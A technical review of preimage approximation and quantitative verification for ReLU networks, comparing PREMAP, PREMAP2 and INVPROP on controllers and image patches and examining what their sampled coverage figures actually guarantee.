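One remedy is to use the output constraint only in layers near the output. Kotha and colleagues did this for robustness verification, which succeeds when the inner approximation is the whole box. They added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons, narrowing the ranges only in the last two intermediate layers. Of 116 difficult cases, α,β-CROWN alone verified 48 within five minutes each. With INVPROP, it verified six that had previously timed out.

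This remedy doesn't make it easier to handle networks with many inputs. INVPROP refines its approximation by splitting the input box, which Kotha and colleagues warn may not scale to higher dimensions.

### Towards a hybrid

Kotha and colleagues suggested in 2023 that INVPROP's tighter neuron ranges could improve PREMAP. Zhang and colleagues later proposed the same combination as future work, using PREMAP to select regions and splits and INVPROP to tighten the bounds. Work from 2025 and 2026 provides parts of this hybrid.

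PREMAP2, by Björklund and colleagues, comes closest to this approach. When it splits on a neuron, it carries the new constraint backwards to narrow the ranges of earlier neurons and of the inputs. Suppose the neuron's input is x₁ + x₂ − 1 on the box [−1, 1]². On the active side, x₁ ≥ 1 − x₂ ≥ 0, and likewise x₂ ≥ 0, so each input's range shrinks to [0, 1]. PREMAP2 then updates the later layers with ordinary bound propagation, which avoids searching for multipliers at every neuron.

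The same formula would also work for a violated output condition. Applying it to −0.5 − x₁ ≤ 0 from the two-neuron example gives x₁ ≥ −0.5, the result of INVPROP's first round. But PREMAP2 uses only split constraints. These hold for every input on one side of the split, so PREMAP2 can keep one set of neuron ranges for all output conditions.

Two verification papers provide other components. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) generalises INVPROP's theorem from an output constraint to linear constraints on neurons in any layers, and to activation functions other than ReLU. In principle, the resulting formula could handle a violated output condition and several neuron splits together. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints already available during branch and bound to narrow the ranges of all neurons with little extra computation. Neither paper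 is about maximising the volume of an inner approximation.

The two-neuron example suggests that a hybrid could cover much more of the preimage per split. If we cut x₂ at 0 and repeat the tightening in each half, the enclosure in the lower half converges to x₁ ≥ 0.7 + 0.2x₂, with a mirror image in the upper half. After this single cut, the region outside the enclosures has an area of 3.2, or 93.1% of the preimage. PREMAP with input splits needed four cuts to reach 92.2%.

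Cutting x₁ at 0 instead would leave the 77.6% unchanged, because the left half contains no violating inputs and the bound in the right half again converges to 1/3. Yet PREMAP's greedy rule ranks this cut higher, because it compares areas computed without the output constraint. A hybrid would have to tighten the bounds for every candidate cut before comparing the cuts, which would make an already slow rule slower.

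## Measured coverage, number of polytopes and running time

Zhang and colleagues timed PREMAP against the exact method on two tasks whose networks are small enough for both methods to handle. PREMAP split on inputs and stopped once it reached 90% coverage. Its coverage ratios, like all those below, are estimated from samples.

| Task | Free inputs | Hidden neurons | Polytopes, exact | Polytopes, PREMAP | Seconds, exact | Seconds, PREMAP | Coverage, PREMAP |
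|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average of four lots) | 2 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 3,175 | 1.1 | 94.5% |
| VCAS (average of nine networks) | 3 | 21 | 131 | 15 | 6,363 | 10.8 | 90.8% |

The VCAS networks take four inputs, but the box fixes the other aircraft's climb rate, so only three can vary.

The exact method's running time depends on the number of activation patterns and hardly at all on the number of polytopes in the preimage. The preimage for lot 3 has 7 polytopes and took 3,184 seconds, while the one for lot 2 has 20 and took 3,197 seconds. Dividing the average times by 2²⁰ patterns for parking and 2²¹ for VCAS gives 3.03 milliseconds per pattern for both. The program therefore seems to try every pattern, so each additional neuron doubles its running time. At that rate, a network with 30 neurons would take about 38 days and one with 40 about a century.

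The article describes the parking network in two ways. The running example gives it two hidden layers of ten neurons, and the appendix gives it one hidden layer of 20. Both versions have 2²⁰ patterns, so the timings don't show which is right. With one layer, each neuron switches along a straight line, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions, each with one pattern. With two layers of ten, at most 3,136 patterns can occur. Nearly all of the million patterns are impossible in both versions, and an exact program that visited only the possible ones would have much less work. PREMAP's speed-ups, about 2,800-fold on parking and 590-fold on VCAS, are therefore specific to the exact program it was compared with.

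Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) independently repeated the VCAS comparison in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, using both programs as baselines for their rival method. On their desktop computer, the exact method took 6,352 seconds and PREMAP took 12.8, and each produced the same number of polytopes as before.

### Larger boxes and higher targets

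The exact method cannot handle the three controllers, which have 128 or 512 hidden neurons. For each controller, Zhang and colleagues ran PREMAP on three boxes that differ only in the range of one input. Every run reached the target of 75% coverage within the limit of 1,000 iterations.

| Controller | Hidden layers | Inputs | Output conditions | Polytopes, smallest to largest box | Seconds, smallest to largest box |
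|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2 × 64 | 4 | 1 | 25, 42, 66 | 13, 20, 31 |
| Lunarlander | 2 × 64 | 8 | 3 | 18, 67, 97 | 14, 48, 76 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 × 256 | 8 | 6 | 211, 409, 677 | 183, 324, 590 |

Dubinsrejoin has six output conditions because the controller chooses a rudder setting and a throttle setting separately, from four options each.

Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly linear in the size of the input region. On Dubinsrejoin, the number of polytopes per unit of length stays between about 1,020 and 1,130 as the length of the varied range increases from 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6. This fits how the bounds work. The error of a chord depends on the neuron's range, which depends on the size of the region, so PREMAP has to cut until the regions are small enough for useful bounds. Doubling the length of one side of the box roughly doubles the number of regions of that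 size needed to fill it.

By the same reasoning, doubling all eight sides of the Dubinsrejoin box could require up to 2⁸ = 256 times as many regions. The linear trend may not hold for smaller boxes either. When Zhang and colleagues compared input and neuron splits, they used the range from −0.1 to 0 for the same input, and two polytopes covered 94.5% of the preimage. The range from −0.1 to 0.1 in the table needed 211 polytopes to cover 75%. Perhaps most neurons are stable in the smaller box, or the added half contains most of the difficult region.

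The number of polytopes grows roughly linearly with the target coverage for Cartpole, but climbs steeply for Dubinsrejoin as the target approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of output conditions and the size of the network.

PREMAP always refines the region with the largest gap, so the early cuts recover large pieces of the preimage. The remaining gaps are mostly thin pieces near its border, where even a small error in a bound excludes points that belong to the preimage. Each output condition can contribute its own part of the border. A point is included only if all K bounds are at least zero there, so one loose bound is enough to exclude it.

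Covering the last few percent can take many more polytopes when the network has more inputs. Suppose the preimage's border is slanted relative to every input axis, and PREMAP covers it with small boxes and misses a fixed share of each. To halve the missing volume, PREMAP has to halve the side of these boxes, which takes twice as many boxes along the border in two dimensions and 2⁷ = 128 times as many in eight. This calculation is pessimistic, and Cartpole's roughly linear growth shows that a real controller with four inputs can do much better, at least over the targets tested.

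Marzari and colleagues gave PREMAP a coverage target of 90% on the largest Dubinsrejoin box, and it stopped at 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes after 656 seconds. In Zhang and colleagues' run, 677 polytopes covered 75.0%. Roughly comparing the two runs suggests that the next 3.7 percentage points took another 325 polytopes, or about 88 per point, compared with an average of 9 per point up to 75%.

On the largest Cartpole and Lunarlander boxes, the outside runs produced exactly the published numbers of polytopes, 66 and 97, in 32 and 85 seconds. PREMAP draws random samples, so the exact agreement probably means both groups used the same random seed. The runs confirm that others can reproduce the results, but they don't show how much the results vary with the samples.

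Zhang and colleagues also measured how long PREMAP takes to reach a certified proportion of 90%, meaning 90% of the whole box rather than of the preimage. They chose boxes in which one action is clearly right. In the Lunarlander box, for example, the craft is descending rapidly, so the controller should fire its main engine. PREMAP took 5.6 seconds for VCAS, 12.1 for Cartpole and 429 for Lunarlander.

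### How PREMAP2 reduces the number of cuts

PREMAP2, Björklund and colleagues' successor to PREMAP, concentrates on neuron splits because it is meant to handle images. It keeps the original refinement loop but computes bounds, draws samples and chooses neurons differently.

After a split, PREMAP usually recomputes only the final bound. PREMAP2 also narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons, using the method from the previous section.

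When a region has too few samples left, PREMAP2 first draws points from the whole box and keeps those that fall in the region. This is wasteful when the region is small, so it then switches to hit-and-run sampling. Starting from a known point in a polytope, it picks a random direction, finds the two points where the line in that direction crosses the polytope's boundary, and moves to a random point between them. Consecutive points are close to each other, so it takes several steps before recording each sample.

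The polytope for this procedure comes from linear bounds on the split neurons. It encloses the region but can also contain points outside it, so PREMAP2 runs the network on each sample and discards any on the wrong side of a split.

The published pseudocode also defines each side of a split by the actual sign of the neuron's input. This keeps the set correct and leaves no strip uncovered, but splitting on a deeper neuron can produce pieces that are not polytopes. To test whether an input is in such a piece, we have to run part of the network as well as check the linear inequalities.

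The largest improvement comes from choosing neurons differently. Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP's balanced rule along with nine other scores, and found that it tends to slow the improvement in coverage. PREMAP2 uses a weighted sum of four scores:

- *Gap* (weight 0.25) is the error of the chord at zero, −ul/(u − l).
- *Under* (0.5) multiplies the neuron's lowest possible input by its coefficient in the linear bound on the network's output.
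- *Area* (0.75) measures the triangle between this linear bound and zero over the neuron's negative inputs.
- *Extra* (1.0) is the average height of that triangle at the sample points where the neuron is inactive.

The last three scores estimate how much error relaxing the neuron adds to the output bound. They cover only negative inputs, where the neuron's true output is zero, so any other value is an error.

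The earlier one-input example shows the effect. The function was

g(x) = 0.5 − 0.1 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.8)

on the interval [−1, 1]. The balanced rule chose the first neuron, although a split on the second would cover almost the whole preimage. The chord for the first neuron has slope 0.5, so its coefficient in the output bound is −0.05. Its lowest input is −1, which gives an *under* score of 0.05. For the second neuron, the slope is 0.1, the coefficient is −0.4 and the lowest input is −1.8, so the score is 0.72. *Area* and *extra* also favour the second neuron by a wide margin. *Gap* alone would choose the first, since it ignores the coefficients, but it has the smallest weight. PREMAP2 therefore makes the useful split first.

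Björklund and colleagues found the weights by trying random combinations and measuring how much coverage each gained per second. They fitted a statistical model to the results. Its predicted score is 0.837 for the chosen combination and 0.832 for the best combination of three scores, with an uncertainty of about 0.01, so the exact weights matter little. The trials used the same kinds of tasks as the comparison with PREMAP, which may give PREMAP2 a slight advantage in that comparison.

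PREMAP2 also saves time by fixing neurons when all samples fall on one side of their border. The other side is then either impossible to reach or has almost no volume. PREMAP2 can find all such neurons with one run of the network on the samples and fix them together before the slow search for slopes. Any volume on the other sides stays uncovered, but the approximation remains correct.

Björklund and colleagues switched off each change in turn on image tasks to measure its effect. The new scores helped most, and the shortcuts helped considerably. Narrowing the hidden ranges had only a minor effect because the extra calculations used up much of the time it saved, especially in convolutional networks. They suggest switching it off for larger networks. A hybrid with INVPROP could have the same problem, since INVPROP's repeated rounds of tightening take even longer.

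### Convolutional networks and patches

In a convolutional network, each neuron in the first layer takes input from only a small window of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so it has few weights but many neurons. Björklund and colleagues' convolutional network has 28,800 neurons in the first layer alone, compared with 900 across all three hidden layers of their fully connected network.

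A convolution is a linear operation, so linear relaxation still works, and the libraries that PREMAP uses already supported convolutions. The original PREMAP only lacked the code to handle the additional dimensions of the data. Björklund and colleagues added that code to PREMAP too, so they could compare the two programs on the same networks.

If an attacker can change only a patch, most neurons in the first layer are unaffected. With windows of 3×3 pixels, a 6×6 patch reaches at most 64 window positions. With 32 neurons per position, at most 2,048 neurons in the first layer can be unstable, which is still far more than the 300 in the first layer of the fully connected network.

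The experiments used 32×32-pixel colour images from the GTSRB (traffic signs), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 datasets. The patches ranged from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels and were placed at random positions. Each pixel in a patch could take any colour, which gives 27 to 108 free inputs. The target was 90% coverage within ten minutes on one graphics card.

The next table gives the GTSRB results for inner approximations, leaving out cases that needed no split. It includes ProbSpec, the branch-and-bound program for probabilistic verification that compares inputs by interval arithmetic.

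| Network | Program | Average coverage | Runs that reached 90% | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 37% | 32% | 420 |
| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 84% | 79% | 146 |
| Fully connected | ProbSpec | 5% | 4% | 540 |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 31% | 30% | 425 |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 69% | 68% | 221 |
| Convolutional | ProbSpec | 5% | 5% | 531 |

PREMAP2 completed about 2.5 times as many cases as PREMAP on the fully connected network and 2.3 times as many on the convolutional one. The paper's introduction rounds these figures up to a threefold increase. ProbSpec splits only on inputs, so Björklund and colleagues didn't expect it to do well with so many inputs.

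On the convolutional network, runs tend to reach either high coverage or very little. Of the runs, 68% reached at least 90% coverage, and the overall average was 69%, so the others averaged at most 24%. A run on a single stop sign shows why. The patch was an irregular triangle, which a simulated sunbeam could brighten up to white. For some time PREMAP2 certified nothing, because the bounds were too loose to yield any polytope. Coverage then rose at a slowing rate. A run that reaches the time limit during the first phase therefore ends with zero coverage.

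These figures are coverage ratios, so a run that reaches 90% has covered 90% of the harmless patches, not of all patches. The difference is usually small in these experiments because most patches don't change the predicted class and the preimage fills nearly the whole box.

Patches near the centre of an image took longer than those near the edge on GTSRB and SVHN. Central patches were also harder for PREMAP on MNIST. Björklund and colleagues also moved a 4×4 patch across a speed-limit sign and found that approximation was hardest around the digit 5. Other signs in the dataset differ only in that digit, so the network's output depends heavily on those pixels.

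### PREMAP2 on the controllers

Björklund and colleagues also compared the two programs on the parking task, VCAS and the three controllers. Both used neuron splits and ran without a graphics card, again for at most ten minutes. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task | Target | Coverage, PREMAP | Coverage, PREMAP2 | Regions, PREMAP | Regions, PREMAP2 | Seconds, PREMAP | Seconds, PREMAP2 |
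|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 90% | 91.5% | 100% | 10.5 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| VCAS | 90% | 90.5% | 96.4% | 31 | 7 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Cartpole | 75% | 26.6% | 77.6% | 4,662 | 16 | 600 | 21 |
| Lunarlander | 75% | 48.8% | 75.0% | 4,930 | 172 | 600 | 30 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 75% | 0% | 46.5% | 3,725 | 1,421 | 600 | 596 |

PREMAP2 used fewer regions than PREMAP on all five tasks, although it took longer per region on the three controllers. It was at least 20 times as fast on Cartpole and Lunarlander, a lower bound because PREMAP timed out on both. On parking and VCAS it was less than five times as fast, so the introduction's claim of at least a tenfold improvement doesn't hold for all five tasks.

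The comparison also puts PREMAP at a disadvantage by running it without input splits, which suit small controllers better. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of input splits for Cartpole and Dubinsrejoin. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PREMAP with input splits needed 31 seconds and 66 polytopes on the same Cartpole box, not much slower than PREMAP2. On the same Dubinsrejoin box, it reached 75% coverage in 183 seconds, whereas PREMAP2 reached only 46.5% in ten minutes. The computers differed, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap. PREMAP with input splits can still be the better choice for a controller with eight inputs.

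The INVPROP experiments include a small classifier with two inputs and an extra output for unfamiliar data. PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds, without a graphics card, to cover 90% of the inputs that this network treats as familiar. INVPROP's outer approximation certifies only that inputs outside it are unfamiliar.

### Who measured what

Marzari and colleagues independently confirmed PREMAP's results on VCAS, Cartpole and Lunarlander. All the figures for PREMAP2 come from Björklund and colleagues themselves. Anyone can check them, since the code is public under the MIT licence, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms' *Premap2*.

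Speed matters more when a program has to compute preimages repeatedly. Clement and colleagues do this during training, using a related sampling-based method to find the regions where a safety certificate still fails.

*Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (Hess and Feuerriegel, 2026) avoids the refinement loop by changing the network. Its model outputs the smallest of Q terms, each of which grows with a stretched distance from its own centre. The output is at most t exactly when the input lies within a certain radius of at least one centre, measured by that term's stretched distance. The preimage is therefore a union of at most Q ellipsoids, and computing it requires only one radius for each term. The ellipsoids may overlap, so adding their volumes can overstate the volume of the preimage. The method requires training a new model of this form, so it cannot compute the preimage of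 an existing ReLU network.

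## What a reported coverage figure guarantees

If a PREMAP run ends with polytopes that fill 90.8% of the box, the linear bounds prove that the network gives the required output at every point in those polytopes. The 90.8% figure is proven only if the program calculated the volume exactly rather than estimating it from random samples. A coverage ratio, which divides the volume of the polytopes by the volume of the true preimage, is even less certain because the preimage's volume is also an estimate.

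### Every point has the required output

The proof that each polytope lies inside the preimage does not involve sampling, so too few or badly placed sample points cannot invalidate it. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and programs compute the bounds in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding 784 terms, one for each MNIST pixel, can produce an error of up to about 0.005% of the sum of their absolute values, and the backward pass computes many such sums. A computed lower bound can therefore be slightly above the network's true value, and a point very close to a polytope's border could have the wrong output.

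A program can prevent this by rounding all lower bounds down and all upper bounds up. It can also replace the condition g̲ᵢ(x) ≥ 0 with g̲ᵢ(x) ≥ ε, where ε is larger than the total rounding error. Both remedies make the polytopes slightly smaller. The deployed network also runs in floating-point arithmetic, so the proof holds for it only if ε covers its rounding error too.

The guarantee also depends on a correct implementation, for example of the constraints at the border of a neuron split.

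### Checking a quantitative property

To check a quantitative property (I, O, p), PREMAP refines the approximation until one of three things happens:

- The polytopes fill at least a share p of the input region I, and the program returns True.
- The program has fixed every unstable neuron as active or inactive and the volume is still too small, so it returns False.
- The program reaches the iteration limit and returns Unknown.

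Zhang and colleagues call a verification algorithm sound if the property holds whenever the algorithm answers True. They call it complete if it never answers Unknown and the property fails whenever it answers False. They state that PREMAP's check is sound when it splits on inputs, and both sound and complete when it splits on neurons in a piecewise linear network.

Soundness takes one line to prove. The union T of the polytopes lies inside the preimage, so

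vol(preimage)/vol(I) ≥ vol(T)/vol(I) ≥ p

To prove completeness, Zhang and colleagues consider the case where every neuron is fixed. The network is then linear in each region, so the linear bounds equal the true functions and the polytopes together are the exact preimage. If they fill less than the share p, the property is false. Splitting the input doesn't always lead to this case. When a neuron's border runs diagonally through the box, some region always contains part of it, however small the regions become, and the neuron stays unstable there.

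In practice, completeness also requires enough iterations. The experiments were capped at 1,000, so the program could answer Unknown. For deeper neurons, the program must also replace the approximate borders of its regions with exact ones once the earlier neurons are fixed. Otherwise the strips along those borders stay uncovered, and an answer of False could be wrong.

In PREMAP2, a False would also be unreliable, because PREMAP2 discards some sides of splits for lack of sample points, and those sides might contain the missing volume.

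If the region I is a polytope other than a box, Zhang and colleagues list its corners, take the smallest and largest value of each input to get an enclosing box, and run PREMAP on that box. They add the inequalities that define I to every polytope, so that the result stays inside I. The program also has to compute or estimate the volume of I, because it is no longer the product of side lengths.

### Exact or estimated volume

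The soundness proof relies on the exact volume of the polytopes, but the pseudocode in the journal version by Zhang and colleagues calls EstimateVolume instead. With an estimate, the program can return True when the property is false. For example, if the polytopes and the preimage both fill 89.9% of the box but the samples give 90.1%, the program wrongly confirms the property for p = 0.9. An estimate that is too low can lead to a wrong False.

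The first version of PREMAP used a second test to avoid returning True incorrectly. When the estimate reached the target, the program calculated the exact volume and returned True only if it also reached the target. Otherwise, refinement continued. The soundness proof applies to this algorithm, but the journal version keeps the proof and omits the second test.

Zhang and colleagues write that their guarantees are exact even though sampling guides the refinement. The membership guarantee is exact, but a certified proportion is exact only if the final volume is. Björklund and colleagues also describe the quantitative guarantees as exact rather than statistical, but later in the paper they acknowledge that volumes calculated from samples are not exact.

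Zhang and colleagues checked quantitative properties with p = 0.9 on the VCAS, Cartpole and Lunarlander boxes in which one action is clearly right. In the VCAS box, the pilot's aircraft is climbing and the other is descending, and the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". In the Cartpole box, the cart is right of centre and moving right, and the controller should push left. The polytopes filled a reported 90.8% of the VCAS box and 90.0% of each of the other two.

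The VCAS figure is probably exact, because the first version gives the same share, running time and number of polytopes and describes the share as exact. The first version also gives an exact result for the parking network on the box [0, 1]², where two polytopes fill 95.2% of the box, which is enough to prove the property for p = 0.95.

The evidence is mixed on whether the coverage figures for Cartpole and Lunarlander, which are new in the journal version, are exact or estimated. Zhang and colleagues write that they can add up the volumes of the individual polytopes because these don't overlap, which suggests an exact calculation. But the printed algorithm uses an estimate, and we would expect a result of 90.0% from a program that stops as soon as its estimate reaches 90%.

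The article doesn't give the number of sample points for these runs. The best available guide is the 10,000 points the researchers chose after their earlier Cartpole test. An exact calculation would settle the question, and it should be manageable for Cartpole, with 11 polytopes in four dimensions, and probably for Lunarlander, with 120 polytopes in eight dimensions.

### What 10,000 samples would support

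Suppose the three shares were estimates from 10,000 fresh points, drawn uniformly from the box after the polytopes were final. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. With n independent points, the probability that the measured share exceeds the true share by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

For 99% confidence, we set this to 0.01 and get t = √(ln 100 / (2n)), which is 0.0152 for 10,000 points. The true share is therefore at least the measured share minus 1.52 percentage points, with 99% confidence.

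Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so its bound is loose when the quantity can only be 0 or 1 and is mostly 1. The number of points inside the polytopes follows a binomial distribution, so we can calculate a tighter bound directly from that distribution.

| Task | Polytopes | Reported share | Lower bound, Hoeffding | Lower bound, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 6 | 90.8% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
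| Cartpole | 11 | 90.0% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| Lunarlander | 120 | 90.0% | 88.5% | 89.3% |

On these assumptions, the VCAS result would support p = 0.9 with the binomial bound but not with Hoeffding's, which would require about 36,000 points. The other two results would not support p = 0.9 with either bound, because a measured share of exactly 90.0% has no margin for sampling error.

Testing more points would narrow the margin. Checking whether a point is in the union is fast because it only involves linear inequalities, not running the network. With a million points, Hoeffding's margin is 0.15 percentage points. For Cartpole and Lunarlander, it would be easier to refine the approximation a little further. If the polytopes filled a measured 91% of the box, 10,000 points would give a binomial lower bound of 90.3%.

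Sampling can also be limited to the regions that need it. With input splits, each region is a box of known volume, and if its linear bounds are nowhere negative, the polytope fills the box. In the two-neuron example, this is true of the left half after the first cut, so half the box is certified exactly and only the polytope in the right half needs a volume estimate. If all 10,000 points go there, the margin for the whole box is half as large.

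None of these margins depend on the number of inputs. An exact volume calculation quickly becomes impractical as that number grows, but if we can draw 10,000 points uniformly from the box, we can estimate a set's share of it as precisely for images as for Cartpole states.

These shares treat all inputs in the box as equally likely, which may be far from true in use. With PREMAP2's optional weights w, the estimate becomes a weighted average. To measure how much precision this costs, Björklund and colleagues calculate the effective sample size,

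n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 100 of 10,000 points have weight 1 and the rest have weight near 0, n_eff is about 100. The estimate is then roughly as precise as one from 100 unweighted points, for which Hoeffding's margin is 15 percentage points. Björklund and colleagues advise that reliable estimates need very many points when n_eff falls below about 1% of the sample.

### Reused points and repeated tests

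The calculation above assumes fresh points, but PREMAP2's pseudocode uses the same points twice. The program searches for slopes that make the polytope cover as many of the sample points as possible, or nearly so, then stores those points with the polytope and uses them to estimate its volume. The estimate tends to be too high because the search favours slopes that happen to suit the sample.

Suppose the search chooses between two polytopes, one covering the left half of a region and the other the right half, and picks the one that contains more sample points. Each has a true share of 50%, but the chosen polytope contains on average 62.3% of the sample with ten points and 50.4% with 10,000. A search over many slopes can fit the sample more closely than a choice between two polytopes, so its bias can be larger.

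The stopping rule also biases the reported figure upward. PREMAP tests the total volume after every iteration and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target, so it's more likely to stop when the estimate is too high. Suppose the target is 90% and the polytopes fill 89.7% of the box. An estimate from 10,000 points reaches the target about 16% of the time. If the share stays near 89.7% for five iterations and PREMAP draws new points for each test, the chance that at least one test passes is 59%.

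Making each test stricter is one way to correct for repeated tests. For 1,000 tests to have a combined error probability of at most 1%, each may have an error probability of at most 0.001%. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 points then rises from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. This correction is valid only if each test uses points that had no influence on the polytopes.

A simpler approach is to let PREMAP stop as usual, fix the polytopes, and then test once on a new sample. If this test fails, the program can refine further and test again with new points. To keep the total error probability below 1%, we can allow 0.5% for the first attempt, 0.25% for the second, and so on. The first version of PREMAP avoids both biases with an exact second test, which needs no allowance for error.

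PREMAP2 computes confidence intervals with the bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples its points with replacement, recalculates the volume each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. When PREMAP2 splits on neurons, the interval also has to account for uncertainty in the volumes of the regions themselves. The active side of a neuron, unlike a box, has no simple volume formula, so the program multiplies the volume of the original box by the fraction of points that stayed in the region at each split. If ten splits each keep half of 2,000 points, the estimated volume of the final region has a standard error of about 7%.

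These errors partly cancel in the total. If the estimate for one side of a split is too large, the estimate for the other side is too small by the same amount. Björklund and colleagues preserve this relationship by using the same resampled points for both sides. With 2,000 points per region, their 90% intervals were less than one percent wide for most tasks.

They confirmed that the ordinary volume estimates fell inside the intervals at least 90% of the time. A stronger check would compare the intervals with exact volumes, for example on the parking network. Resampling also can't remove the bias introduced by the search for slopes, because it reuses the search's points. Computing the intervals from fresh points would avoid this bias.

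### Coverage as a ratio of two estimates

To compute a coverage ratio, PREMAP also needs the volume of the true preimage, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from random points. The volume at which PREMAP stops depends on this estimate, so if the estimate is too low, PREMAP stops too early and overstates its coverage.

When both volumes are estimated from the same points, the coverage ratio is the number of points in the polytopes divided by the number in the preimage. Points outside the preimage don't affect it. In the parking task, the preimage for each lot fills about a quarter of the box, so about 2,500 of 10,000 points would count. A measured coverage of 94.5% would then support a lower bound of about 93% at 99% confidence. If a preimage filled only 0.1% of the box, about ten points would count. If nine of those ten were in the polytopes, the measured coverage would be 90%, but the lower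 bound would be about 50%.

An outer approximation makes it possible to prove a coverage ratio without sampling. If U contains the preimage, then vol(U) is at least the volume of the preimage, and so

coverage ratio ≥ vol(T)/vol(U)

The right-hand side contains only unions of polytopes, whose volumes a program can calculate exactly when there are few inputs.

Zhang and colleagues report both inner and outer approximations for the same tasks. For parking lot 1, the inner approximation has 0.957 times the estimated volume of the preimage, and the outer one has 1.092 times. Dividing the first number by the second cancels the preimage volume and gives a coverage of at least 87.6%. The bound for the largest Cartpole box is only 60.6%, mainly because PREMAP stopped refining at targets of 0.75 and 1.25, which guarantee a ratio of just 60%. These bounds would be proven if the volumes of the two approximations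 were exact.

### 100% coverage where a verifier could not decide

In the MNIST experiment with noise 0.04, PREMAP reported 100% coverage with two polytopes where α,β-CROWN had returned "unknown". Zhang and colleagues say the figure is correct "up to sampling error". That qualification matters here because robustness fails if even one image in the box gets the wrong label.

If all n random points fall inside the polytopes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the uncovered share q is the solution of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. This is about 3/n, or 0.03% of the box for 10,000 points. The bootstrap would miss this uncertainty because every resample would contain only covered points, so its interval would run from 100% to 100%.

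In 784 dimensions, 0.03% of the volume can contain a wide variety of images. A box that keeps 99% of every pixel's range has only 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the original box's volume.

Random points also rarely come near the images that matter most for robustness. Suppose each of an image's 784 pixels may change by up to ε in either direction, and the network's score is equally sensitive to every pixel. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by 784ε. In a random image, most shifts cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one random image in six million changes the score by even a fifth as much in the harmful direction. If the polytopes left out all the images that do, 10,000 random samples would almost certainly not reveal the omission.

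There is a deterministic check for full coverage. A polytope fills its region if none of its linear bounds is negative anywhere in the region. For a bound aᵀx + b on a box where input j ranges from lⱼ to uⱼ, the minimum is

b + Σⱼ min(aⱼlⱼ, aⱼuⱼ)

If this minimum is at least zero for every output condition in every region, the union is the whole box and the network is robust on it. The MNIST result has two regions and nine output conditions, so the check requires computing 18 minima.

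These two regions come from a neuron split, so they aren't boxes. It is enough for each bound to be non-negative on the whole original box. If a bound is negative somewhere in the box, a linear programming solver can minimise it over a smaller polytope that encloses the relevant side of the split. The enclosure uses the upper bound on the neuron's input for the active side (h̄(x) ≥ 0) and the lower bound for the inactive side (h̲(x) ≤ 0), so every image in the box belongs to at least one enclosure.

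PREMAP's two polytopes may well fail this check. α,β-CROWN uses the same kind of linear bounds but chooses its slopes to raise the minimum, whereas PREMAP chooses them to increase volume. If one split were enough for a proof, α,β-CROWN would have had a good chance of finding it. But α,β-CROWN also used an exact solver to tighten the neuron ranges, which may have left little time for splitting, so its "unknown" result is only weak evidence that the check would fail. PREMAP could improve its chances of passing by searching again in both regions for slopes that raise the minimum. If the check still failed, the robustness question would remain open, but every image inside the two polytopes would still provably get the correct label.

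### A split can lose volume

Zhang and colleagues give a proof in an appendix to the journal version that a split never reduces the volume, leaving aside randomness in the search for slopes. But an earlier example with one neuron shows that the volume can decrease even without randomness.

For g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.1 on the whole interval [−1, 1.5], CROWN's fixed rule selects a lower slope of 1, which gives the exact preimage [0.1, 1.5], with length 1.4. PREMAP would split the interval at its midpoint, 0.25.

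| Region | Slope | Lower bound on g | Inner approximation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1.5], before the split | 1 | x − 0.1 | [0.1, 1.5] | 1.4 |
| [−1, 0.25] | 0 | −0.1 | empty | 0 |
| [0.25, 1.5] | none needed | x − 0.1 | [0.25, 1.5] | 1.25 |

The split reduces the total length from 1.4 to 1.25 and the coverage from 100% to 89.3%. Most of the left part's range is now negative, so the rule changes the slope to 0, and the left part loses the points from 0.1 to 0.25.

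PREMAP's own search has the same problem. In the left part, the smoothed length is 0.59 for a slope of 0 and 0.48 for a slope of 1, even with unlimited sample points, so the search also ends with an empty set. Recovering the lost piece takes two more splits, at −0.375 and −0.0625. The region from −0.0625 to 0.25 is mostly positive, so both methods select a slope of 1 there.

The proof goes wrong where it compares the linear bounds before and after a split. Zhang and colleagues argue that narrowing a neuron's range tightens both the upper and the lower line. This is correct for the upper line, which is a chord, but the lower line becomes looser for positive inputs if its slope changes from 1 to 0.

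If each new region reuses its parent's slopes, the lower lines stay the same or become exact and the chords can only get tighter, so the argument works for input splits. PREMAP can then search for better slopes starting from the parent's, but it should keep the parent's slopes unless the new ones give a larger polytope.

An even simpler fix is to keep the parent's polytope. Its bounds hold throughout the parent region, so they also hold in each half. In the example, the left part would keep [0.1, 0.25] and the total would stay at 1.4. This also works for neuron splits, provided the program keeps the part of the old polytope in the strip along the border. If the program compares the old and new polytopes by sampling, it may occasionally keep the smaller one, but the approximation is still correct.

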